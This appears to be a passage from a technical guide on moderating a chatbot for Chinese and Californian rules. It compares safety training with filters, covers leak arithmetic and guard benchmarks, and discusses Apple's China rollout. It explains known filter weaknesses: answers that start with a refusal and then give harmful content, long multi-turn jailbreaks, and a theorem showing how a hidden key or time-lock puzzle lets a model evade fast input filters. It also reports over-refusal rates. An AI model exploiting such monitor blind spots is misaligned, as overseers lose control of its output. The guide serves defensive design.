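The studies of political refusals mostly concern models that withhold too much, but a model trained elsewhere can also let through content that local people would immediately recognise as forbidden or harmful. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (Zhang, 2025), a small comparison of five chatbots, lists "Winnie the Pooh" among the terms that Chinese systems must avoid, because people use the character to mock Xi Jinping. A foreign model may treat the name only as a reference to a children's book. A blocklist would catch the name but would also block parents asking for a bedtime story, so the entry in the content standard needs to list such requests as permitted.

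Discrimination raises the same problem. The Chinese list includes regional origin and occupation, and an insult based on someone's home province may contain no word that an American safety team would think to label.

It is difficult to measure how often models miss such things. In the study by Lipphardt and colleagues, models moderated about 56% of the statements that applied to several countries, a higher share than for any single country's set. Subject matter could explain the whole difference, because the shared set contained 105 of the 106 generally dangerous requests and nearly half of the hate speech, while the national sets were mainly about politics and religion. The result therefore may not mean that models recognise general harms better than local ones.

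The researchers' method for building the national sets is more useful to an operator. They drafted statements from news and reports, then asked 12 colleagues, all native speakers and citizens of the countries concerned, to check the translations and suggest additions. On average, the reviewers added ten statements to their country's set. The operator of the example app could ask local reviewers to do the same for its content standard, then test the model on whatever they add.

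## Decide what to train into the model and what to leave to the layer

The operator of the example app now has a list of mismatches between its content standard and its model. The model writes a secession leaflet that Chinese law forbids and refuses to answer a painkiller question that the operator wants answered. For each mismatch, the operator can change the model's weights, the system prompt or the moderation layer.

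### Compare the three tools

| | Safety training | System prompt | Moderation layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Days to months, with retesting | Minutes | Minutes for a blocklist or threshold; longer for a retrained guard model |
| Limits by country and age | The same for everyone, unless the operator keeps separate copies of the weights | One text for each group | One configuration for each group |
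| Use of context | The whole conversation | The whole conversation, through the model | Often a single message or answer |
| Proof for a regulator | Test scores | The text, but not that the model follows it | Test scores and a log of every flag |
| Cost | High at the start, little per message | Very low | A charge for every check, plus reviewers' wages |
| After someone downloads the weights | Remains until someone trains it away | Gone | Gone |

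An operator with users in several countries will probably care most about the second row. A model behaves much the same for every user, whereas a filter can apply different settings depending on the account's country and age. The operator can train a second copy of the model for one country, but it then has to test two models and repeat the work whenever it moves to a new version.

Safety training makes better use of context than a moderation layer typically does. The model reads the whole conversation before it answers, so it can respond differently to a nurse asking about overdoses than to a user who has spent an hour describing despair. Many guard models judge one message or answer at a time. The operator can give the guard the whole conversation, but then pays for it to reread the earlier messages at every turn.

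The computing a guard needs for each word grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights. If the app's model has 70 billion weights, a guard with 0.3 billion, the size of GLiGuard, adds about 0.4% to the computing for each word it reads. A guard with 27 billion adds nearly 40%.

Regulators sometimes ask for a count, as California does for annual crisis referrals, and the operator can get it from the layer's log. For safety training, the operator can show how often the model refused a sample of test questions, but it can't point to the place in the weights that holds the rule.

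A developer who publishes weights can't rely on a moderation layer. One option is to remove text about a dangerous subject from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that the resulting protections are hard to remove later and resist some attacks better when combined with an additional safety-training method.

Removing text from the training data is less effective for the subjects that local content laws cover. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared four training-text filters with three guard models. Each guard flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had caught, and the main reasons included intellectual property, privacy and politics. The guards often disagreed, so a flag doesn't prove that a sentence was harmful. Still, an operator can't assume that a developer who filtered its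 training text also removed the content that Chinese law lists.

### When local rules reach users elsewhere

A rule trained into a model's weights stays with the model wherever it is deployed. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the think tank CEIAS, tested how far this affects answers about countries other than China. A researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and entities, in English and in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 first discussed Australia and then the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

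The table shows how often material about China substantially displaced the answer on the ten most affected topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| Average | 24% | 59% |

Questions about food or geography got normal answers unless they were about Taiwan. The sensitive topic seemed to trigger the official language, whichever country the question named.

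The experiment does not isolate the cause. The questions went through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosting companies that may add system prompts or run altered versions of the models. An AI model scored the answers, and each question was asked only once. But Naseh and colleagues found similar restrictions in an earlier DeepSeek model that they ran from downloaded weights, so training is a plausible explanation. Qwen's much lower figures suggest that a developer can work under Chinese law with less of this spillover, although Qwen did badly on questions about countries' Taiwan policies.

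Nobody outside China has to use a model whose developer serves only China, but a Californian operator that does use one can't repair these answers with a filter. The filter could block the official slogans, but it couldn't supply the missing answer about Australia.

### A rule of thumb, and three hard cases

These differences suggest a way to assign each entry in the content standard:

- Train a rule into the model if it applies to all users and takes judgement to follow.
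- Put it in the layer if it applies to one country or age group, may change at short notice, or has to leave a record.
- Do both if a single missed violation could do serious harm.
- Use the system prompt to describe the service and its users, and don't rely on it alone for a binding rule.

Over-blocking by the model is an exception: the operator has to fix the painkiller refusal through the prompt or the weights.

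**Political speech.** The secession leaflet is lawful in California, so by this rule the ban belongs in the layer. But Chinese law also requires at least 90% of the model's unfiltered answers to pass testing. If the model gave forbidden answers to 15% of the test questions, the operator would have to retrain it or choose another.

The best solution is probably a separate copy of the weights for China. Training it can take little data, as the 30-example experiment by Naseh and colleagues showed, but the restrictions can spread to other topics, so the operator would need to retest the copy on the history and culture questions it must answer. The layer can then handle names and events that become sensitive from one week to the next.

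**Self-harm.** The same sentence may call for comfort, factual information or an emergency number, depending on what the user said earlier. A filter that blocks the sentence leaves a person in distress with an error message. The model therefore needs training to answer well, while the layer detects suicidal statements, adds the crisis line and records the referral. The layer should still withhold an answer that encourages suicide. It also handles duties that depend on age, such as the reminder California requires for minors every three hours.

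**Child sexual abuse material.** No market permits realistic sexual images of children, and a single one can do serious harm, so both the model's training and the moderation layer should address them. Training is unusually difficult because possessing the material is a crime in most countries, so developers can't freely collect examples. Hash-matching finds known files that users upload but misses newly generated images, which have no fingerprint on record, so an image service also needs a classifier on its output. Laws on drawings and written fiction vary more, but an operator can avoid most of those differences by banning both under its own policy.

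### Work out what the two together let through

Suppose users send 1,000 forbidden requests and the model gives violating answers to 100 of them, or 10%. If an output filter catches 90 of those answers, 10 get through, or 1% of requests. If it catches only 50, because the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the filter, 50 get through, or 5%.

The share that gets through is

leak = m × (1 − c),

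where m is the share of forbidden requests that the model answers and c is the share of *those answers* that the filter catches. It is easy to use the wrong value for c. A vendor may measure its filter on a general collection of forbidden texts, many of them obvious. A safety-trained model refuses most of the obvious requests itself, so the filter receives a harder selection. The operator should measure c on violating answers from its own model.

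The same calculation can use a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the probability that two checks both fail on the same input as

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate failure rates. If both are 10%, this becomes P = 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A leak of 5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 1 the leak is 10%, and the filter adds nothing.

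Over-blocking accumulates. If the model wrongly refuses 3% of permitted requests and the filter wrongly blocks 2%, independent errors affect

1 − (0.97 × 0.98) = 4.94%.

If the filter blocks only harmless requests that the model would refuse anyway, the total rate of wrong refusals stays at 3%. If the two never overlap, it reaches 5%. CEIAS reports that the Chinese standard allows wrong refusals on at most 5% of the harmless test questions, so a product with no overlap would only just pass if the test covered the model and filter together.

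Real guard models can wrongly flag more than 2% of harmless prompts when the wording is difficult. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested a new guard on harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as one about not wanting to "bomb" a school test. The guard wrongly flagged 4% of them. With a model that wrongly refuses 3%, the combined rate of wrong refusals would be about 6.9%. If one in 50 of the example app's 10 million daily messages sounds alarming, that makes nearly 14,000 wrong refusals a day. Applying the same rate to all 10 million would greatly exaggerate the problem, because most messages don't sound alarming.

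### How far the errors coincide

The closest measurements come from related settings. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied checks on AI agents, which are models that take actions such as deleting a database. Yang tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges against 560 actions that they should have stopped.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
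|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges come very close to the bad case in the arithmetic above. The rules were less accurate than the second judge but worked better alongside the first, because they missed different actions. Accuracy alone was also a poor guide when Yang added rules for cloud services. The rule set then missed 20% fewer actions on its own, but a group of three judges would have stopped all the extra actions it caught.

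These results favour using a simple check, such as a blocklist, alongside an AI one. They do not show that a blocklist is enough, because the rules missed 53% of the actions in a set they had not been written to cover. Results for chat content may also differ from those for computer commands, and nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the checks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment is closer to the operator's situation because it includes both a model and a guard. They sent a small open-weight model 800 prompts designed to overcome safety training. Without safeguards, the model gave harmful answers to 73.5% of them. With the guard, which blocked all but 14 prompts, that fell to 1.4%. By these figures, the guard let through about 1.9% of the prompts on which the model failed, close to the 1.75% it let through overall, so there is little sign that the guard was more likely to fail on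 those prompts.

This is weak evidence for a modern product. The researchers deliberately chose a model with little resistance, so its failures included easy cases as well as hard ones. A well-trained model fails less often, and its remaining failures are more likely to be hard for a guard to catch too.

The same study's results on over-blocking are more worrying. The researchers put seven safeguards around the model and tried 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The model alone refused 8. Adding up the refusals from separate tests of each safeguard predicted 60, but the assembled system refused 83, including 23 that the model had not refused with any single safeguard. Some of the safeguards change what the model reads, so they can affect one another. Adding up separate results is useful for planning, but finding the product's real refusal rate requires testing the whole product.

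### Why a guard and a model make the same mistakes

Similar models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, had the same underlying architecture, or were more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models became more capable. An operator choosing between two equally accurate guards should therefore prefer the one less closely related to its main model. But in Yang's tests, judges from different companies shared many errors, so switching suppliers may not help much.

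Training data can also cause the model and the guard to fail on the same answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that, in two datasets used to train guards, answers containing a refusal were almost always labeled "unharmful". Developers often produce such examples with safety-trained models. A guard can learn from them to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, even when the rest of the answer is harmful. If the main model begins to decline but then gives the forbidden information, such a guard may let the answer through.

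Language is another likely cause. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews evidence that models' own safety behaviour weakens outside English, and notes that training data for multilingual guards relies heavily on machine-translated English examples. One study it cites found harmful answers about three times as likely in languages with little training text as in those with plenty, even when users weren't trying to cause harm. The gap may be smaller for widely used languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards outside English tended to be only slightly weaker, though the difference varied with the type of harm. An operator should still calculate c separately for each language it supports.

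### What a weaker filter cannot guarantee

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on input filters used by an operator that does not trust its model. The operator can send the model test prompts while building the filter, but the finished filter can't read the model's weights and must let ordinary prompts through.

According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a second source of prompts such that the second source can make the model produce harmful output, but no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

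The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but slow to solve. A standard example is to calculate

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r over and over, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two primes, which only the puzzle's maker knows. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. A solver has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. The maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 as a shortcut. Ten doublings give an exponent of 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and 2⁴ is 16. With very large primes and a large t, the difference in time becomes enormous. A slow, powerful model could solve a puzzle that a fast filter has no time to open, so the filter could not see what was inside.

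The theorem rules out a general method for building fast external input filters that work for every possible model, but it does not show that a particular product's filter will fail. Ball and colleagues built the model for the proof and accept that its behaviour is contrived, but they point out that weaknesses in cryptography have also looked artificial before someone exploited them. That is a reason for caution about guarantees, but someone who asks the example app for a secession leaflet is making the request openly, rather than hiding it in a puzzle.

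The theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model, though such a filter would be expensive and would need its own safety training. It also does not cover a filter that can read the model's internal workings. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) suggests that this second kind could be useful, because in languages with little training text, models often represent a request internally as harmful but fail to refuse it. An operator that runs its own weights could build a filter that checks for that internal signal.

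Output filters are also easy to build, in principle, where harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for harms that nobody can recognise from the text, even with a filter stronger than the model. Their example is a business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. Most of the content that the law lists, such as nude images and encouragement to suicide, is easier to recognise than that, though emotional dependence is closer to the business plan example.

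Another version of the theorem also covers stronger input filters, if the model secretly shares a key with the person writing the prompts. So when an operator downloads weights from a developer it doesn't trust, a filter can't replace checking where the model came from.

### Does a filter remove the reason to fix the model?

The first argument for a layer is reliability. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied blocking in five Chinese services: Baidu's chatbot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They argue that safety training isn't dependable enough for strictly enforced rules, and found that the services still relied on older blocking methods around their models. These companies have strong reasons to train the restrictions into their models, so their use of filters as well is good evidence that they find training alone insufficient. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they may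 also add filters to satisfy officials who expect keyword lists.

Critics of this approach worry that the filter becomes a substitute for a safe model. Once the finished product passes its tests, more safety training costs money and brings no visible improvement. If the filter breaks or someone runs the weights without it, nothing blocks the unsafe model's outputs. DeepSeek's tests found R1 less safe without its layer, as critics would expect, but they don't show that having a filter led DeepSeek to do less safety training.

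*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) sets out the usual argument for using both, an approach engineers call defence in depth. No single safety method is reliable enough, so a system needs several, as a nuclear plant has both dependable equipment and emergency plans. The benefit depends on the methods not failing together and on the operator maintaining each one. The law can influence whether the operator does so. China's test of raw output gives a company a reason to improve the model, whereas a regulator that tests only the finished product lets the company choose whether to improve the model or the layer.

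An operator sometimes has a good reason to leave the model unchanged. Anthropic puts safeguards around Fable and offers the same underlying model to vetted scientists under the name Mythos, which would be impossible if training had removed the ability that the safeguards restrict. The case for leaving the model unchanged is weaker for content that no customer should receive.

Filters can also help improve the model. Each confirmed flag on an answer identifies a request that the model handled badly, which the developer can use for training. But these examples include only the mistakes that the filter caught. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, when one model checks another and the two agree, nothing distinguishes a shared mistake from a correct answer.

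Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model gives 100 violating answers and the filter catches 50. The developer then trains the model until it no longer gives the 50 that were caught. The model's failure rate falls from 10% to 5% and the filter has nothing left to flag, but the 50 answers the filter missed still reach users. The product would look much safer on the operator's charts, so people also need to read a random sample of unflagged conversations, within the limits of privacy law.

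### Apple's service in China

Apple has had to choose between these approaches for its AI features, called Apple Intelligence. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that on 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration put Apple's service on its list of approved providers, a requirement for offering generative AI to the Chinese public. Alibaba confirmed that its Qwen model would be part of the service.

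Apple announced the launch plans on 31 October. According to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026), users can access Qwen through Siri and Apple's writing tools, and Apple asks permission before sending Qwen a question, document or image. Testing began on 4 November. As of 2 December, the public release was still due that month with the iOS 27.3 update, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

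How Apple controls content is less certain. In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was building software to analyse and modify the output of Apple's models on the device. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* describes it as an intermediary layer with built-in censorship, which would filter content without the user knowing. Neither that report nor the later announcements show that the product Apple is launching includes this layer.

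In August 2026 Reuters reported a different approach, according to The Standard's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibabas support*. Three unnamed people said Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support. Apple and Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment, and it was unclear how this model would work alongside Qwen. The regulator's July decision concerned Apple's service, so it does not confirm that Apple trained its own model.

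If both reports are accurate, Apple may have moved from filtering a general model to training one for China, or it may now do both. Doing both is likely because the Chinese standard calls for tests of a model's raw output and also for software on the device that reviews what the model generates. Using a separate model only in China would also keep Chinese political rules from affecting Apple's customers elsewhere. Apple can afford to maintain such a model, but a smaller operator might have to license one that the Chinese authorities have already approved.

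## Build the filters and set their thresholds

Once the operator of the example app knows which rules its moderation layer has to enforce, it can choose filters ranging from a word list to a large language model that is given the content standard for every decision. The more expensive kinds make better use of context. But nearly all messages are innocent, so even an accurate filter can produce far more false flags than correct ones. It helps to work out what error rates the app can tolerate before comparing products.

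### What the error rates mean for 10 million messages

Recall is the share of violations that a filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted messages that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If 0.1% of the app's 10 million daily messages break the standard, there are 10,000 violations and 9,990,000 permitted messages each day. The table compares two filters with 95% recall.

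| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Violations missed | 500 | 500 |
| Permitted messages flagged | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 8.7% | 48.7% |

In general,

precision = r × v / (r × v + f × (1 − v)),

where r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and v is the share of messages that break the standard. When v is this small, lowering f does far more for precision than raising r. Perfect recall would lift the first filter's precision only to 9.1%.

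The first filter classifies 99% of messages correctly, and a supplier might advertise that figure, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly, because only 1 message in 1,000 should be flagged.

Most published tests report F1, which combines precision (p) and recall (r) as 2pr / (p + r). F1 also depends on how common violations are. The first filter would have an F1 of 97% on a test with equal numbers of forbidden and permitted messages, but 16% on the app's own traffic. Readers can therefore use published F1 scores to rank filters evaluated on the same test, but not to predict how many flags will be wrong in a product.

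### Keyword lists

A keyword filter compares each message with a list of forbidden terms. Software can combine the list into one search structure and read the message once, so checking even a very long list takes almost no computing.

Deciding what counts as a match is harder. Most filters first standardise the text, for example by ignoring capitalisation and converting Traditional Chinese characters to Simplified ones. If the filter ignores word boundaries, a ban on "sex" also catches "Essex". Chinese has no spaces between words, so a short term can appear by accident where two harmless words meet. Exact matching misses misspellings and substituted characters that sound alike. Adding these variants to the list catches more violations but also causes more accidental matches.

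CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the English translation of the Chinese standard, suggests a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. Each of the eight risks in the political group needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine kinds of discrimination at least 100. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the operator decides how to distribute the other 7,500.

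These figures are in the appendix on assessment methods, which is labeled "for reference". The main text gives no number. But applicants submit their keyword lists when they file a service, so an operator with a much shorter list should expect questions.

A long list can produce many false flags even if every term looks sensible. If a service handles 10 million innocent messages a day and each of 10,000 terms appears in just one of them, the list will wrongly flag about 10,000 messages, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Before adding a term, the operator can run it over a day's messages and read a sample of the matches. The operator should also record why each term was added, because a name that was sensitive during one week's news may cause only false flags a year later.

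Even a well-kept keyword list doesn't account for context. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a small open-weight input filter, notes that the vocabulary of a harmful request also appears in journalism, legal analysis and support for victims. A list that catches the secession leaflet will also catch a school essay on the same province. Keywords work best for exact names, slogans and links, and for rules that have to change the same day.

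### Classifiers with fixed categories

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a list, so it can separate some of the essays from the leaflets. Older classifier services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, score a text against a fixed set of categories. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) notes that these services were not designed for the long exchanges people have with chatbots and struggle to support new categories.

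GLiGuard, a newer guard with 0.3 billion weights, keeps most of the speed. It scores every label in one pass, whereas larger guards generate a verdict piece by piece. Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 87.7 on five sets of user prompts, against 89.4 for the best of six larger guards, with up to 17 times less delay. The operator can choose which supported labels each check uses. "Separatism" is not a supported label, so the guard would need further training for the Chinese product.

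A filter that assigns several labels needs a rule for combining them. GLiGuard can mark a message as unsafe if the general safety label is unsafe or if any harm category is detected. It also has a rule that marks an answer as safe whenever the filter detects a refusal, but an operator should leave that rule off because forbidden content can follow a refusal. Zaratiana and colleagues got their best average scores by combining only the safety label and the harm categories.

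### Guard models that write a verdict

Most of the larger guards are language models fine-tuned specifically for moderation. They follow the design Meta introduced with Llama Guard in 2023. The operator gives the guard an instruction, a list of categories and the conversation. The guard then writes either "safe" or "unsafe", and if the content is unsafe, it names the category. The probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" can serve as the score.

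Alibaba's Qwen3Guard follows this pattern, and the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes its construction in unusual detail. The guard has open weights, comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and supports 119 languages and dialects. The team trained it on 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. Larger Qwen models voted on labels for examples that had none, and translation software extended the data to more languages. The nine categories include violence, self-harm, copyright, political misinformation and jailbreak attempts, the last of which applies only to users' messages.

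Qwen3Guard labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. To find the controversial cases, the team split its data in two and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example controversial where the two models disagreed. The operator can choose a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

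Which mode works better depends on how strict the standard is. On ToxicChat, which has permissive labels, the largest version had an F1 of 69 in strict mode and 83 in loose mode. On Aegis, which is stricter, it scored 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. The report's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode's score on each test, but an operator usually has to pick one mode in advance. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard.

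Qwen3Guard's clearest advantage is on Chinese politics. On the Qwen team's own 1,412-prompt test of politically sensitive content, the largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode, while the other guards scored between 6 and 48. This is strong evidence that an ordinary guard is inadequate for the Chinese product, but weaker evidence that Qwen3Guard is adequate, because its developer wrote both the test and the category. That category covers demonstrably false information about governments, history and public figures. A leaflet that calls for secession may contain no false statements, so the operator still has to test the guard on such leaflets.

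### Models that read the rules each time

Adding a rule to a fixed-category guard requires the operator to collect examples and retrain it, whereas with a guard that takes a written policy as input alongside each message, the operator only has to add a paragraph to the policy. OpenAI released a guard of this second kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, with open weights in October 2025. It reasons about whether the content breaks the operator's policy before giving a verdict.

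This flexibility is valuable because guards tied to fixed categories do much worse when the rules change, according to *LPG* (2026), which compares the two approaches. But a guard that reads the policy has to process more text. If the policy is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the message is 100, the guard processes 21 times as much text as the message alone. It can store its processing of the policy and reuse it, which removes most of the extra work, but any written reasoning still takes time on every message.

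A model can also read a policy and still apply it incorrectly. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested models on written policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest had independent rules, the next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest used unfamiliar policy frameworks. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 54.2% on the benchmark's main measure. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but an operator shouldn't assume that a much smaller guard model can follow a forty-page standard.

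Smaller guard models did noticeably better when they judged one rule at a time. For the example app, this suggests splitting the content standard into its entries and writing each one so that it makes sense alone. Checking all 31 risks on the Chinese list this way would take 31 verdicts per message, so it is only practical for messages that already look suspicious.

Roblox, a games platform with many young users, built a guard model meant to apply whatever list of categories it receives. Nandwana and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 384,233 examples. To teach it to handle different lists, they kept each dataset's original categories instead of merging them, added written reasoning to many examples, and varied the order in which the model had to give its reasoning, verdict and category.

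Nandwana and colleagues then tested Roblox Guard on 2,872 exchanges that experts had labelled under Roblox's own rules, which cover unusual subjects such as asking for donations and directing users to other platforms. Roblox Guard had an F1 of 79.6, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. It did well mainly because it had been trained on Roblox's rules. Its training data included examples that models had written from Roblox's policy, and without them its score fell to 20.3. Nandwana and colleagues present the guard's performance as evidence of adaptability, but this drop suggests otherwise.

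That is still useful to an operator with unusual rules, since it suggests that generating training examples from the rules can matter more than the choice of guard. The test provides weaker evidence about the rarer rules, because several categories had five examples or fewer.

Roblox Guard took about 870 milliseconds to check a typical exchange of 790 tokens. At the example app's average of 116 messages a second, about 100 checks would be running at once, and more in the evening.

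### Turn the rules into training data

Anthropic's method centres on this use of generated examples. The company writes a "constitution" that describes forbidden and permitted content in plain language, and language models then generate training examples of both. The finished classifier doesn't need the constitution as input, so it is faster than a guard model that reads its policy, but adding a rule requires generating more data and retraining.

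*HaloGuard 1.0* applies the method to an open-weight input filter in 46 languages. Its constitution has 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories, and its developers generated a harmless partner for each harmful subcategory. The partner keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary but changes what the user wants. For the example app, one pair might be a request for a leaflet urging a province to secede and a request to explain to a class why an earlier secession campaign failed. A filter can't separate the two by looking for mentions of secession, so training pushes it to use the rest of the sentence.

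The smaller version, with 0.8 billion weights, wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven public tests. At that rate, the example app would wrongly flag nearly 430,000 prompts a day. But the public tests contain many borderline prompts, so the rate in ordinary traffic should be much lower. The developers reviewed the remaining failures and concluded that most of the apparent misses were labeling errors in the tests. They have an interest in that conclusion, but it is a good reason to read the failures before rejecting a filter over a few percentage points.

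### Where current guards fail

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 18 guards on prompts, written reasoning and final answers in English and Chinese. Three large models decided by majority vote which items were unsafe. The table gives F1 scores for some of the guards. One of them, which the paper calls GPTSafeGuard, appears to be the 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

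| Guard | Weights (billions) | English prompts | Chinese prompts | All reasoning | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 7 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 69.1 | 57.4 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| GPTSafeGuard | 20 | 86.1 | 89.9 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, smallest | 0.6 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, largest | 8 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
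| PolyGuard | 8 | 90.6 | 93.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 | 87.5 | 91.0 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

About 57% of the prompts were unsafe, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 73. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than that on prompts in both languages. Among the better guards, size made little difference. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored within three points of the largest on prompts and answers, and matched the much larger GPTSafeGuard on answers. GPTSafeGuard's main advantage, which this test didn't measure, is that it can take new rules.

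Most of the guards did worst on reasoning, so an operator that stores the model's reasoning or shows it to users needs a filter tested on reasoning. Wu and colleagues also asked the guards to quote the words that justified each verdict. Even the best guard's quotations matched the reference passages poorly, with scores between 12% and 15%, so a reviewer can't rely on the guard to point out what was wrong with a long answer.

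**Languages.** The good Chinese scores in the table don't extend to every language. In the Qwen team's tests on a multilingual set of prompts, WildGuard's F1 was 94 in English but 17 in Arabic, while the largest Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored 92 and 88. A guard that works well in a language can also miss content that local rules restrict. One version of PolyGuard had the best Chinese prompt score of all 18 guards in *TRACE*, but another version scored only 48 on the Qwen team's Chinese political prompts.

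**Specialist subjects.** A general guard may not recognise a harmful request in technical language. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so someone asking how to obscure haircuts may be asking for help with deception. For *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and had a language model write harmful and harmless prompts around them. On a test labelled by experts, the guard they trained on this data beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses.

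Some of their labels are debatable. They count a question about how to profit from differences in betting odds as harmful, although they acknowledge in a note that this isn't always illegal. An operator that used the data without checking it would adopt a stricter standard than its own. For the example app, a pharmacist should review the medical examples before the guard learns to flag more questions like the one about painkillers.

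**Long conversations.** A guard has to read the whole conversation to catch a request that the user builds up over many turns. If each turn adds 300 tokens, rereading the conversation after each of 20 turns covers 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 63,000 tokens, compared with 6,000 if the guard reads each turn once. Here too, the guard can save and reuse its earlier work.

Giving a guard the whole conversation doesn't guarantee good results either. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) trained three guards on full conversations and tested them on long jailbreak attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron guard caught 99% of the attempts, Llama Guard 3 caught 75% and Qwen3Guard caught 55%. The study used only 779 training conversations, and Llama Guard's result varied widely between training runs. These figures also don't show how many innocent conversations each guard would flag. But the guards differed enough that an operator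 should test long conversations separately, since a good score on single messages is weak evidence of how a guard will handle long conversations.

### Images

An image product needs filters for the user's text, for any picture the user uploads and for the picture the model makes. The kinds of image filter are similar to those for text. Hash-matching is the equivalent of a keyword list, image classifiers have fixed categories, and newer guards take a picture together with a written policy. A written policy is useful when the same beach photograph is acceptable in a service for adults but forbidden in one for children.

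*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether image guards follow the policy they are given or have only learned what usually counts as unsafe. One part of its benchmark uses policy families that its own guards were trained on, and another uses policy definitions held out of that training. An operator can run a small version of this test by giving a guard the same 100 pictures under two policies and checking that the verdicts change where they should. The benchmark also times each guard, because users must wait for the check before they can upload or see a picture.

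### Put a cheap filter in front of a strong one

The operator can use two filters in sequence. The first uses little compute and checks every message, then passes the suspicious ones to a stronger filter, which decides whether to block them. The first filter's threshold can be low because its flags don't block anyone on their own.

Suppose the example app's first filter flags 99% of violations and 5% of permitted messages. Of the messages that reach it, the second filter flags 96% of violations and 2% of permitted messages.

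| | Violations | Permitted messages |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Flagged by the first filter | 9,900 | 499,500 |
| Flagged by both | 9,504 | 9,990 |

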